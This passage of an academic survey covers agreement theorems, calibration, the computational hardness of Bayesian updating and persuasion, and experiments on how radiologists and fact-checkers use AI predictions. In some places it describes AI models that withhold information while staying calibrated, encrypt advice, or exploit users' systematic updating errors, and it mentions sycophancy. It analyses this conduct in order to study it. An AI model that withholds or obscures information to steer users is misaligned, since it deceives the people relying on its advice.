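With more than two parties, only one has to be conversation-calibrated toward all the others, while the others need to be conversation-calibrated only toward that party. A user could take this central role in a discussion with five models. The limit would then be 2n/(ε²δ) with n = 6 parties, or 12,000 rounds.

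Part of the argument holds without any assumption about the doctor, as long as the model is calibrated. Each of the model's replies is still at least as accurate, on average, as the number the doctor gave just before it, apart from an error that shrinks as the records grow. But her next answer can undo the improvement, and the conversation may never end.

### Bayesians pass the test, and so do others

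A Bayesian with a correct prior is conversation-calibrated because her prediction is the average outcome given everything she knows, including the other side's last message. Collina and colleagues prove this by imagining that the outcome is redrawn at random from her posterior just after she speaks. This changes none of the probabilities, and it makes her prediction the true average by construction. Over many days, the random differences between predictions and outcomes cancel out.

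Two Bayesians with the same correct prior also get a guarantee for a single conversation. If the cases are independent draws from that prior, all days are statistically alike, so a limit that holds on 90 percent of days must hold with 90 percent probability on the first day. The resulting bound is 3/(ε²δ) messages, which matches Aaronson's result up to a constant.

Someone can be conversation-calibrated without being a Bayesian. Suppose half of all patients recover, and the doctor has a blood test that would let her predict a 90 percent chance of recovery for half of them and 10 percent for the rest. If the model predicts 50 percent every day, and she ignores the blood test and always answers 50 percent, both are conversation-calibrated and they agree immediately.

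The requirement does rule out some of the mistakes described earlier. The regulator who neglected the base rate could find and correct her error using records of how past drugs turned out, without knowing the true prior or the design of the trial.

### Agreement on a poor answer

Even perfect Bayesians can agree on a poor prediction. Suppose a treatment works only for patients who have exactly one of two gene variants. Half of all patients have each variant, independently of the other. The doctor has the patient's test result for the first variant, and the model has the result for the second. Each predicts a 50 percent chance of success. They agree at once and exchange nothing further, although their combined information determines whether the treatment will work.

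This is a parity problem, in which the answer depends on whether the number of "yes" bits is odd or even. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) proves a more general result. It constructs games in which perfect play would earn almost the maximum utility, but an Aumann-style exchange falls short no matter how long it runs. It also shows that lasting agreement is accurate in games of low complexity.

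What the parties exchange also matters. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, study a chain of parities in which exchanging probabilities works and exchanging actions does not. Take three bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The doctor knows b₁ and b₃, the model knows b₂, and a treatment works with probability

0.5 + 0.20 b₁ + 0.15 b₁b₂ + 0.10 b₁b₂b₃

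Suppose b₁ = +1, b₂ = −1 and b₃ = +1. If the doctor and the model exchange probabilities, the doctor starts with 0.70, which reveals to the model that b₁ = +1. The model then outputs 0.55, from which the doctor infers that b₂ = −1. She arrives at 0.45, the correct value, and decides against the treatment.

If the doctor and the model exchange only recommendations, the doctor starts with "treat". The model's estimate is 0.55, so it also recommends treatment. It would have done so whatever b₂ was, so the doctor learns nothing. They agree to treat, and such an agreement is wrong in a quarter of all cases. The damage in this example is modest because the two choices are nearly equal in those cases (0.45 against 0.55).

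### When agreement is accurate

The parity problem arises because each piece of information is worthless alone but valuable in combination. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) proves that agreement does imply accuracy when the parties' information consists of *substitutes*, meaning that already knowing one party's information does not increase how much learning the other's reduces the squared error.

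For example, suppose half of patients have a disease and two independent tests for it are each right 80 percent of the time. The first result lowers the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.16, a gain of 0.09. The second lowers it to about 0.12, a gain of only about 0.04. In the gene example, by contrast, the first piece of information doesn't lower the error at all, and the second lowers it by 0.25.

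The theorem needs a stricter condition called *rectangle substitutes*. The gains must keep diminishing after the conversation has ruled out some of what each party might have seen, whichever possibilities it has ruled out. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls this a strong requirement. But if the condition fails by at most δ, the error bound grows by only δ.

The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into short intervals. If Alice and Bob nearly agree, their estimates usually fall in the same interval, so Bob would learn little from hearing which interval Alice's estimate is in. An outside observer who knew that interval would barely change their estimate after learning the rest of Alice's information. Because Alice's and Bob's information are substitutes, the rest of hers is no more useful to Bob, who already has his own, than to the observer. So Bob's estimate must be close to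 what he would believe if he knew everything Alice knows.

If the average squared gap between the two estimates is at most 4ε, each estimate's average squared distance from the fully informed one is at most 10ε^(1/3). This bound is weak for ordinary levels of agreement. For a typical gap of 0.1 it is 1.36, which is uninformative because the squared distance can never exceed 1. To guarantee a typical distance of 0.1 from the fully informed estimate, the two parties would have to agree to within about 0.00006.

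Frongillo and colleagues assume honest Bayesians with a common prior. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) drop the common prior and Bayesian updating, and aim for a weaker guarantee. They compare the parties' final predictions with the best rule in a limited class, instead of with the best use of all the information. The main example is the class of linear rules, which multiply each piece of information from either party by a weight and add up the results.

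Calibration alone is not enough for this, as the doctor who ignored her blood test shows. Each party must instead have no *conversation swap regret*. Sort the days by the party's own prediction and the other's previous one, as before. Within each group, no rule h that uses only the party's own information x may do better than the predictions it made:

Σ (pₖ − y)² ≤ Σ (h(x) − y)² for every rule h in the party's class

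The doctor fails this test. On the days when both sides predicted 50 percent, her average squared error was 0.25, and a rule based on her blood test would have had an error of 0.09.

The theorem also needs a *weak learning* condition. Whenever some rule using both parties' information predicts better than a constant, at least one party must have a rule using only its own information that does slightly better than a constant. Linear rules meet this condition because if a weighted sum of the doctor's and the model's information is correlated with the outcome, at least one of the two parts must be too.

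These conditions are enough because a sufficiently long conversation includes a round whose predictions come close to satisfying both parties' tests at once. Suppose a joint rule did better on the days when that round's prediction was 0.6. Weak learning implies that one party could then also have improved on 0.6 using its own information, which contradicts its having no swap regret. Later predictions are at least as accurate, so in the long run the final predictions do about as well as the best joint linear rule.

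Collina and colleagues prove that this weak learning condition is less demanding than information substitutes and that their approach requires it. They also extend the result to Bayesians, showing that under any prior, two Bayesians who reach agreement are at least as accurate as the best linear rule with weights of limited size. This is consistent with the gene example, where the best linear rule also predicts 50 percent for everyone.

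### Chains and networks of predictors

Even for linear rules, information may have to travel back and forth. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (Kearns, Roth and Ryu, 2025) gives an example with two independent standard normal variables, x₁ and y. One agent sees x₁ and another sees x₂ = y − x₁, so adding what they see would give y exactly. But x₁ alone carries no information about y, so the first agent predicts 0, which doesn't help the second. The second agent's best prediction is x₂/2, with a mean squared error of 1/2. If the second agent reports this prediction back, the first can double it, add x₁ and obtain y.

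Kearns and colleagues study long chains of agents, each of which fits a linear model to its own data and its predecessor's prediction. If every M consecutive agents together cover all the relevant data, then after D agents the mean squared error exceeds that of the best linear rule on all the data by at most M/√D, up to a constant factor. Halving this bound takes a chain four times as long.

The proof resembles the one for agreement. Errors never increase along the chain, so a long chain must contain a stretch where they hardly fall. The agents in that stretch make nearly the same predictions. Each agent's prediction uses that agent's data well, so the shared prediction uses everyone's data well.

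In the worst case, low error requires a deep network. For every depth D, there are data that a linear rule could predict perfectly, but on which no agent in any network of that depth gets a mean squared error below 1/(D + 1) if each agent sees only one variable. This bound holds even for a central agent that collects predictions from any number of others. A user who asks each of several models one question and combines the answers is like that central agent. She might gain more by passing one model's answer on to the next than by adding another model.

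On two real datasets, chains came close to the best linear rule much faster than in the worst case. *Optimal Rates for Agentic Networked Information Aggregation* (2026) helps explain this by proving that, for any fixed data distribution, the excess loss falls geometrically as the chain gets deeper, at a rate that depends on the distribution.

### Outcomes, averages and honesty

All the guarantees that do not assume a prior require the parties to learn how each case turned out. A regulator who rejects a drug, for example, may never find out whether it worked. Calibration therefore cannot replace debate for tasks whose results nobody can score.

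Learning from outcomes is also slow. In the competition theorem of Collina and colleagues, a provider that switches to a more helpful conversation rule expects the user to benefit immediately. A user who relies on records would first need to see many outcomes from the new model. She could still do well on average in the long run, but the delay would weaken the provider's incentive to switch.

Averages can hide errors about particular people. Consider the patients for whom the model predicted a 50 percent chance that the treatment would work and the doctor then predicted 70 percent. Suppose it works for 70 percent of them. The rate could be 90 percent among the younger patients and 50 percent among the older ones, and the doctor would still be conversation-calibrated. The agreement theorem also guarantees nothing about the remaining 10 percent of days, where difficult cases might be concentrated.

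The human in the conversation must also be calibrated. An algorithm can guarantee that the model is calibrated, but we have to assume that the doctor is, and Nalisnick and colleagues note that people are typically not good at stating calibrated confidence. They also prove that common methods of merging a person's answer with a model's predictions can fail to preserve the person's calibration. Delegating each case to either the person or the model avoids this problem, but it requires knowing which of them is better at which cases. That may be impossible when the person relies on information the system doesn't have.

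Consistent biases are easier to correct. If a forecaster's 90 percent has historically meant 70 percent, the listener can read it as 70 percent. Shi and colleagues prove that such a correction recovers the full benefit of exchanging probabilities in their chain of parities. It works for both overconfidence and sycophancy, here a tendency to shift one's answer toward the previous speaker's, provided the distortion is consistent and never maps two different beliefs to the same report. In their tests with language models, the correction consistently improved decisions.

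Another approach makes no assumptions about the person. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani et al., 2025), a doctor lists the diagnoses she considers plausible, and an algorithm removes some and adds others. It sets its thresholds from past cases to guarantee a chosen probability of keeping the correct diagnosis if she listed it, and another of adding it if she missed it. If these probabilities are 95 and 80 percent and her own list contains the correct diagnosis 85 percent of the time, the final list contains it at least about 93 percent of the time. The guarantees do not limit the length of the final list or cover what she does with it. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) enforces similar constraints over conversations with several rounds.

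The agreement theorems also assume that both sides report honestly, but a calibrated model can still withhold information. In the drug-approval example, the company could replace "pass" with "50 percent likely to be good" and "fail" with "0 percent". Both predictions would be perfectly calibrated, but the regulator would do no better than without a trial. Requiring the company to have no swap regret would rule this out if it knew which drugs were good, because it could have made better predictions. But the regulator could not enforce this requirement by herself, because she would need the company's private data to check for swap regret, whereas she can check calibration from the messages and outcomes.

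## Whether optimal play and exact updating can be computed

Calibration lets a user do without Bayes' rule, but it leaves open whether she could apply the rule exactly. People and machines may be able to approach perfect rationality, or the calculations may be too hard for both, in which case the theorems describe a market that cannot exist. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, has results on each part of the game: reading the messages, designing them, finding an equilibrium and reaching agreement.

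In computational complexity theory, a "problem" is a family of questions, such as finding the shortest route through any list of cities. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size, n. When n is 300, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 90,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A computer a thousand times faster would increase the largest n the second algorithm could handle in the same time by only about ten.

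A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient algorithm for it would also give an efficient algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists think none exists. NP-hardness applies to AI models as much as to people. But it concerns the worst case, and an NP-hard problem can be easy in most cases that come up in practice.

### Reading the messages

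To update her beliefs about a patient, a doctor first needs a prior over everything that might be true of him. With 300 yes-or-no facts, a full table of probabilities would have 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries. A *Bayesian network* replaces this table with a diagram, whose arrows run from causes to effects, and a small table for each fact that lists its probabilities given its direct causes. If no fact has more than three direct causes, 2,400 numbers are enough.

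Updating can still be hard even with the compact description. Cooper proved in 1990 that computing exact probabilities in a Bayesian network is NP-hard, and Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that approximating them within a fixed error is also NP-hard. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* (2013) summarizes both results and adds that they are no reason to stop looking for faster methods.

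The second result has a short proof. Suppose the 300 facts are independent and each is true with probability 1/2. A model then tells the doctor a list of rules, such as "at least one of A, B and C is true" or "A is false, or B is true, or D is false". Each rule mentions three facts and excludes one of their eight combinations. After the first rule alone, A is true in four of the seven remaining combinations of A, B and C, so its probability rises from 1/2 to 4/7. With many overlapping rules, even deciding whether any combination of facts satisfies all of them is a famous NP-hard problem, called 3-SAT. Now suppose the doctor had an efficient way to estimate posteriors, with an error always below 1/2. She could use it to solve 3-SAT:

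1. Estimate the probability of A, given that all the rules hold. If the estimate is at least 1/2, the true probability is above 0, so some solution has A true (if there are any solutions). Otherwise the true probability is below 1, so some solution has A false. Fix A accordingly.
2. Do the same for B, with A fixed, and continue through all 300 facts.
3. Check the resulting combination against the rules. If it fails, no solution exists.

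A method that always estimated the probability to within 0.49 could be used to solve 3-SAT, even though an error that large makes an estimate nearly worthless as medical advice. The difficulty comes from conditioning on the model's message, since every probability was 1/2 before the model wrote anything.

Computing less than a full set of probabilities doesn't help in general. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* proves that finding just the single most probable explanation of the evidence is also NP-hard. Drawing random examples from the posterior is sometimes easier than calculating it. Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* explains that there are probably distributions that can be sampled efficiently but whose probabilities can't be computed efficiently. In the doctor's case, though, one random draw from the posterior would be a solution to the rules.

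A provider could exploit the assumption that users are perfect Bayesians. Suppose its model encrypts the name of the better drug with a public-key scheme and sends the encrypted text along with the public key. A perfect Bayesian has unlimited time to calculate, so she breaks the code and learns the name. Under the competition theorem of Collina and colleagues, this model is therefore as helpful as one that writes the name in plain English. A real doctor would learn nothing from the message. Adding an allowance for small errors to the theorem would not cover her loss, because small errors do not cause it.

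### Designing the messages

A persuader also has to calculate what to reveal. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2015) gives the example of a financial adviser who cares about an investor's long-term returns, while the investor cares only about short-term ones. Each of two stocks is equally likely to be low, moderate or high. Their short-term returns are 0, slightly more than 1, and 2, but only a moderate stock does well in the long term, with a return of 1. If the adviser reveals everything, the investor picks a high stock whenever there is one, and the long-term return averages 1/3. The adviser's best scheme is to recommend the moderate stock when there is exactly one and otherwise to recommend a stock at random, which raises the average long-term return to 5/9. The investor is willing to follow this advice, but her short-term return averages about 1, the same as with no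 advice, compared with about 1.44 under full information.

With two stocks there are only nine possible states. When the states fit in a list, a standard method called linear programming finds the best scheme efficiently, using one variable for each pair of state and action. With 20 stocks, the list has about 3.5 billion states and the program about 70 billion variables. Dughmi and Xu work out when a shortcut exists:

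- If the stocks are independent and have the same distribution, an efficient algorithm finds the best scheme. An even simpler one, which sends a separate signal about each stock, gets the adviser at least 63 percent of the best payoff.
- If they are independent but have different distributions, computing the adviser's best payoff is *#P-hard*, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. An algorithm that produced the right recommendation case by case, without ever computing the payoff, might still exist.
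- If the adviser can only draw samples from the prior, which may have any form, an efficient algorithm gets within ε of the best payoff, provided that the investor follows any recommendation within ε of her best choice.

The last result matters most for users of AI models. A provider can draw samples from past conversations, and many people probably follow advice that is nearly as good as the best. These users therefore get little protection from the fact that perfect persuasion is hard to compute. Yang and Zhang found that the provider's task is harder if the user may instead respond in whichever nearly optimal way is worst for the provider.

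### Finding an equilibrium

A single sender controls everything the receiver hears, but when there are two, she combines their messages and each sender controls only one part. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows why the usual method then fails. A slight change in one sender's probabilities can switch the receiver from one action to another, which makes that sender's payoff jump. The payoff changes smoothly between jumps, but by the paper's rough estimate, there could be up to 10⁴⁰⁰ smooth pieces to search with two senders, ten messages each, ten states and ten actions.

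They prove that finding a sender's best response is NP-hard even with only two senders, and even if a very small error is acceptable. Each message from the rival leaves the receiver with a different belief, so the sender has to design one signal for what are in effect many receivers with different priors. The theorem is about a sender's best response, although Collina and colleagues describe it as a result about the receiver's. The receiver's task is easy in this model because the states are few enough to list, and she only has to apply Bayes' rule to the list.

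Finding an equilibrium among the senders is *PPAD-hard* in general. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known efficient method of finding one, such as finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. Hossain and colleagues' result holds with only two senders, two states and four actions, but it requires many possible messages, some states in which the receiver has no single best action, and particular rules for breaking ties. If competition always brought providers to an equilibrium within a reasonable time, a computer could find one by simulating the competition. There is therefore no general reason to expect competition to reach an equilibrium that quickly, and a theorem about "every Nash equilibrium" may describe outcomes that some markets never reach.

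If the receiver has a single best action in each state, it is easy to find an equilibrium in which all the senders reveal that action, like the two firms that both ran perfect drug trials. With 1,000 actions and four senders, ten messages per sender are enough. The outcome is ideal for the receiver, so it may be bad for the senders.

Hossain and colleagues also trained neural networks to search for *local* equilibria, in which no sender gains from a small change to its signal. Across 1,250 randomly generated games with two or four senders, the networks typically found local equilibria that all the senders preferred to full disclosure. The competition theorem doesn't cover these outcomes because its proof relies on a provider switching to the most helpful conversation rule, which may be a large change.

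In the example of the doctor and two drug makers, each maker's utility is the doctor's plus 0.5 when she prescribes its drug. She gets 0.5 for prescribing the better drug and 0.2 for the worse. Suppose drug A is better for 60 percent of patients, and each model picks one of two messages by coin toss. The doctor learns nothing and always prescribes A, which gives her and maker B 0.38 each. If maker B made its model fully honest, the doctor would get 0.50 and maker B 0.70. But if maker B shifts its message probabilities by only half a percentage point, the doctor's probability that A is better stays between 59 and 61 percent, and she still always prescribes A. A provider that improves its model in small steps would therefore see no reason to take the first step. The doctor stays 0.12 below the benchmark, even though market alignment holds exactly.

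### How much talk agreement takes

Aumann's theorem, that two Bayesians with a common prior cannot agree to disagree, seems to ask a great deal of both communication and computation. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), treats these as separate costs and finds that communication is cheap. To bring their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1 within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, Alice and Bob need on the order of

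1/(δε²)

messages. This is the same order as the limit for calibrated parties, and it doesn't matter whether Alice and Bob know ten facts each or ten billion. Aaronson shows that two-bit summaries of their estimates work about as well as exact numbers.

Aaronson gives a procedure for computing the messages that lets Alice and Bob imitate perfect Bayesians. It assumes that each can evaluate the quantity in any fully described state of the world. It also assumes that each can draw random examples of what the other might know, given their own knowledge, and of what they themselves would seem to know from the other's position.

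1. Before the conversation, Bob draws K examples of what Alice might know. For each of them, he draws K examples of what that Alice would think he might know. He continues in this way, with one level for each message in the conversation.
2. When Alice's message arrives, Bob works out what each imagined Alice would have said, and gives more weight to those who would have said something similar.
3. His new estimate is the weighted average over his examples. He adds a little random noise to it and sends it.

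The noise solves what Aaronson calls the knife-edge problem. If Alice is supposed to say "high" when her estimate exceeds 0.5, and a perfect Bayesian's estimate would be 0.5000000001, she would need an astronomical number of examples to know whether to say it. When perfect Bayesians also add noise to their messages, tiny errors barely change what anyone says. Even a referee with unlimited computing power who sees the whole transcript and everything both sides knew then has almost no chance of distinguishing the imitators from perfect Bayesians.

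With K examples per level and R messages, the procedure draws about K^R examples, which for K = 100 and R = 5 is already 10 billion. The K that Aaronson's proof requires is itself enormous. The total cost is exponential in

1/(δ³ε⁶)

so halving ε multiplies the exponent by at least 64. For ε = δ = 1/2, meaning estimates that differ by at most half of the whole range at least half of the time, the conversation takes no more than 16 messages. The calculation takes more than 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ steps, a number with over 11,000 digits.

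Aaronson nevertheless concludes that computation is not a fundamental barrier to agreement, because the amount required doesn't depend on how much the two sides know, and he expects better procedures to reduce it. He instead blames persistent disagreement on the common prior, which he calls a misguided idealization. But his conclusion about computation assumes the second basic skill, drawing examples of what is true given one's evidence, which the doctor with 300 facts couldn't do. Aaronson shows that people who can already update on their own evidence can, with additional computation, also update on a conversation. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) still lists as open the question of when two parties can reach agreement efficiently.

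### Many objectives and no common prior

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, applies this approach to alignment and considers how long people and capable AI agents need to coordinate and when they can afford the computation. In the published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), N agents have to agree about M objectives, to within ε and with high probability, and they start with different priors. Nayebi proves that in some cases every possible protocol needs on the order of

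M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits of communication, even if all the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Twice as many objectives cost twice as much, and twice as many agents cost four times as much.

Nayebi concludes that nobody can align an AI with "all human values", and that people must settle on a short list. For a user with five models, ten objectives and ε = 0.01, however, the formula gives about 2,400 bits, ignoring constant factors, or roughly 300 characters of text. The number of bits becomes prohibitive only when there are vast numbers of objectives, such as one for every possible state of the world.

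A stronger bound applies to protocols in which the agents first build a common prior and no single bit of a message changes anyone's beliefs too sharply (it also needs some technical conditions on what they know at the start). Let D be the number of possible states and ν a measure of how far apart the priors are. These protocols need on the order of

M × N² × [D × ν + log(1/ε)]

bits. Thirty yes-or-no facts give about a billion states, and for the same user with ν = 0.1 the requirement rises to roughly 39 billion bits. Aaronson's bound doesn't grow with the amount of knowledge because his agents have a common prior from the start. In Nayebi's setting they have to construct one, and the extra term is the cost of doing so.

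Nayebi treats agents with limited computing power separately, using a version of Aaronson's sampling procedure. The bound on these agents' running time is exponential in N²D. Even for two agents who share a prior, have one objective and set all the tolerances to 1/2, it exceeds 10 to the power of 10¹³, a number with more than ten trillion digits. Aaronson's bound for nearly the same case has about 11,000 digits. Both are upper bounds on the running time of particular procedures, and the gap between them shows that neither is a good guide to what agreement requires.

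Nayebi's other result for limited agents is a true lower bound, though only for this type of procedure. If two agents' priors differ only about a rare event of probability ν, they need on the order of 1/ν samples before the first message to find the difference, or about a million samples for a one-in-a-million event. Missing the difference has little effect on average, because an event of probability ν can change an expected utility between 0 and 1 by at most ν. But it could matter a great deal if the event is a catastrophe, whose harm such a scale may understate. Nayebi recommends that overseers concentrate on the safety-critical cases instead of covering everything evenly.

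### What the replies to these results achieve

Worst cases may be rare. This is a good defense of the idealizations against the results on Bayesian networks when cases arise naturally, since diseases are not selected for being hard to diagnose. But the defense is weak when a provider chooses the messages, because a provider that gains from confusing the user can send a hard one every time. The encrypted recommendation is an example that is easy to write and practically impossible to read. More plausible examples would be long answers whose qualifications interact, or a comparison that looks fair but depends entirely on one buried assumption.

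Real problems also have structure, which can make computation easier. In a network where the facts form a simple chain, the time for exact updating grows in proportion to the chain's length, so 300 facts are manageable. Dughmi and Xu's efficient algorithm for identical stocks and the full-disclosure equilibrium of Hossain and colleagues also rely on structure. But having few connections doesn't guarantee that computation is easy. The proof in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* still works for several restricted kinds of network, and it extends Cooper's result to them. The messages can also destroy structure. The doctor's 300 facts were independent, which is the simplest structure possible, until the model's rules made them dependent on each other.

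Another reply is that people can behave almost correctly without calculating anything, as an experienced doctor recognizes a disease without applying Bayes' rule. Results showing that exact answers are hard to compute don't rule this out, but Dagum and Luby's result limits it, because no rule of thumb is approximately right in every case unless P = NP. Experience helps most with messages like those the user has seen before. The reply works fairly well against Aaronson's enormous estimate of the computation required, which is so high partly because he gives his agents no skill at interpreting a conversation. People who have had many conversations presumably have some. The reply is less helpful for establishing how a user would respond to a provider that changes its model, and the competition theorem depends on that response. Choosing a model by its track record avoids the problem of updating,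 but the problem of finding an equilibrium remains.

None of these replies affects Nayebi's general lower bound. The bound applies to the number of bits that agents with unlimited computing power must exchange, so only fewer objectives, fewer agents or a looser standard of agreement can reduce that number.

The remaining reply is that AI can do the computing for the user. NP-hard problems stay hard for AI models too, but a model can handle far larger cases than a person can, and it may find shortcuts the user would miss. However, the model helping her may also be misaligned. If one of the providers supplies it, its advice on how to read the other models is one more message she has to interpret. If she knew that it was aligned with her, and it had as much information as the providers, she would already have the aligned model that the theory uses as a benchmark.

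She doesn't need to trust a helper whose answers she can check. If it gives her a combination of facts that it claims satisfies all the rules, she can test it in minutes, but she has no quick way to check a claim that no such combination exists, or that the posterior probability of A is 0.37. Debate offers a way in principle. The posterior is the number of combinations that satisfy the rules with A true, divided by the total number that satisfy the rules. Two debaters can settle a disputed count by splitting it repeatedly, as with the prime numbers, but the honest debater has to know every count along the way, and computing these counts is #P-hard.

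Simple software whose code outsiders can inspect can apply Bayes' rule without having aims of its own, but it would still need the probability of each transcript in every possible state. For a commercial chatbot, the user would have to get those probabilities from the provider or estimate them from the model's past answers.

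## How well people and AI models update and act

Few users could compute exact posteriors from a long conversation, so any guarantee for real users depends on the errors they make. Some of the theorems tolerate random errors, which partly average out, and others tolerate small errors. Systematic errors are more dangerous because a provider can predict them and design its model to exploit them. Experiments on radiologists, fact-checkers and language models have measured how large the errors are and whether they are systematic.

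### A formula for imperfect updating

Economists often describe imperfect updating with a formula that David Grether introduced in 1980. It uses odds (a probability of 1/3 is odds of 1 to 2) and the *likelihood ratio* of a message, which is how many times more likely the message is if a claim is true than if it is false:

new odds = (likelihood ratio)^b × (old odds)^d

A Bayesian has b = d = 1. In the drug-approval example, the odds that a drug is good start at 1/2, and a good drug is twice as likely to pass the trial as a bad one. After a pass, the odds are 2 × 1/2 = 1, a probability of 50 percent. A regulator with b = 1 and d = 0 ignores the base rate and gets 67 percent. A regulator with b = 1/2 and d = 1 gives the trial too little weight, gets 41 percent and rejects the drug.

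Both mistakes are classic laboratory findings. In the standard experiment, participants see poker chips drawn from one of two bags and estimate which bag they came from. The researchers chose the bags, so they can calculate the right answer. A professional who takes advice from an AI is harder to study, because nobody knows exactly how much she should infer from her own observations.

### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

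Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026; first version 2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, solved this problem by having the same professionals judge the same cases with and without AI. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford's hospital. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and used no other information about the patients. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference diagnoses, so "accuracy" here means agreement with a panel of experts.

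Sixty-eight of the radiologists read cases both with and without the AI. About half waited at least two weeks before seeing a patient's case again, and the rest gave their unaided judgment before seeing the AI's prediction.

The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its predictions, their estimates moved 18 percent closer to those predictions, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 percent, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

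The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled. The AI helped when it confidently predicted that a condition was absent, and it helped radiologists who were unsure. It made radiologists less accurate when its prediction was uncertain, or when they were confident that nothing was wrong. Extra information can't hurt a Bayesian who knows how reliable it is, so these results contradict the assumption that people form correct posteriors.

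Agarwal and colleagues then fitted Grether's formula to the data. The best fit had d close to 1 and b below d, so the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also treated the prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same X-ray.

Giving the AI too little weight cannot make a decision worse if it is the only error. A doctor who does this moves her belief in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever the AI changes her decision, it changes it to the one a Bayesian would make. Treating the AI's prediction as independent of her own evidence can make her decision worse. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who has looked closely at one X-ray puts the chance at 5 percent. The AI outputs 40 percent because of a shadow that she has already examined and judged harmless. Going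 from the 10 percent base rate to 40 percent multiplies the odds by six. If she treats the prediction as new evidence and multiplies her own odds by six, she goes from 5 to 24 percent, even though she has learned nothing new.

Carelessness and ignorance of the tool are unlikely explanations. All participants saw 50 examples of the AI's output and had to answer comprehension questions before they started. Some could earn a bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference. Only 16 percent of those who answered a final survey thought the AI was inaccurate. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists failed to apply Bayes' rule or applied it with a wrong idea of how the AI's predictions relate to their own. The first would violate the assumption of correct updating, and the second the assumption of a correct shared prior.

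### Counting the same evidence twice

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of this second mistake, which economists call *correlation neglect*. In its example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70 percent of the sick and 1 percent of the healthy. The probability of disease is 6.5 percent after one flag and 83 percent after two independent flags. If the AI flagged the patient because of the same test result that alarmed the doctor, its flag adds no information and the probability is still 6.5 percent, but a doctor with correlation neglect believes it is 83 percent.

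Their model makes it possible to calculate when such a person is better off without the AI. Suppose a doctor wants to estimate a patient's ideal dose and has 20 equally informative pieces of evidence. The AI has 10 pieces, and a share s of them are ones the doctor already has. She sees only the AI's overall estimate. *Precision* is 1 divided by the variance, so more evidence means higher precision. Let A be the precision of the AI's evidence, and let T be the sum of the precisions of the prior, the doctor's evidence and the AI's. The mean squared error of a doctor who treats all the evidence as separate is then

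1/T + 2sA/T²

The first term is the error she would have if nothing overlapped, and the second is the penalty for overlap. If the prior and the doctor's evidence each have a precision of 1 and the AI's evidence has a precision of 0.5, her error is 0.5 without the AI and the following with it:

| AI's evidence that the doctor already has | Error if she counts it twice | Error of a perfect Bayesian |
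|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 3 of 10 pieces | 0.448 | 0.443 |
| 5 of 10 pieces | 0.480 | 0.467 |
| 8 of 10 pieces | 0.528 | 0.493 |
| All | 0.560 | 0.500 |

Amin and colleagues prove that any AI helps such a person if she already has less than half of its evidence. If she has more than half, a weak AI makes her judgments worse. With an overlap of 8 in 10, the AI helps her only if its precision exceeds 1.2, and an AI that precise would do better on its own than she would with its help.

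Better models don't necessarily remove the problem. If an AI improves by taking in more evidence from the same kinds of sources, the share of its evidence that its user already knows stays roughly constant. That share would fall if the AI gained access to a new kind of evidence, such as data from a new sensor.

The theorems about competition support consulting several models, but doing so could make the mistake worse. Suppose a claim starts at 50 percent and five chatbots each put it at 80 percent because of the same published study. The correct probability is 80 percent, but someone who treats the answers as five independent opinions multiplies the odds by four for each chatbot and arrives at 1,024 to 1, or 99.9 percent.

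### Fact-checkers who trust themselves too much

Radiologists may be unusual, since they have years of training in forming their own opinions about X-rays. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026; first version 2025) studied ordinary people, who judged online whether statements were true or false. The participants had incentives to answer correctly, and the correct answers came from a public database. An AI fact-checker based on GPT-4o gave the probability x that a statement was true. These probabilities were calibrated, so about 95 percent of the statements with x = 0.95 were true.

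The study centers on V(x), the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing the AI's probability x. Someone who always followed the AI would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. People did significantly worse than that when the AI was confident.

This result also shows that the participants do not meet the weaker condition of conversation calibration, which requires a person's predictions to match the outcomes on average after each message from the AI. If a person's predictions were calibrated on the statements for which x was 0.95, they would average 0.95, and she would be right at least 95 percent of the time by acting on them. The participants were right less often, so either their predictions were not calibrated or they did not act on them.

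The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, but in the fact-checking experiment Agarwal and colleagues found that people responded to the AI's probabilities about as strongly as they should have. They relied too heavily on their own information, which left the AI's with too little influence. Telling people how accurate the AI is would do little to fix this for someone who already judges it correctly. Participants also put less effort into their own research when the AI was confident, although this only slightly affected the quality of their information.

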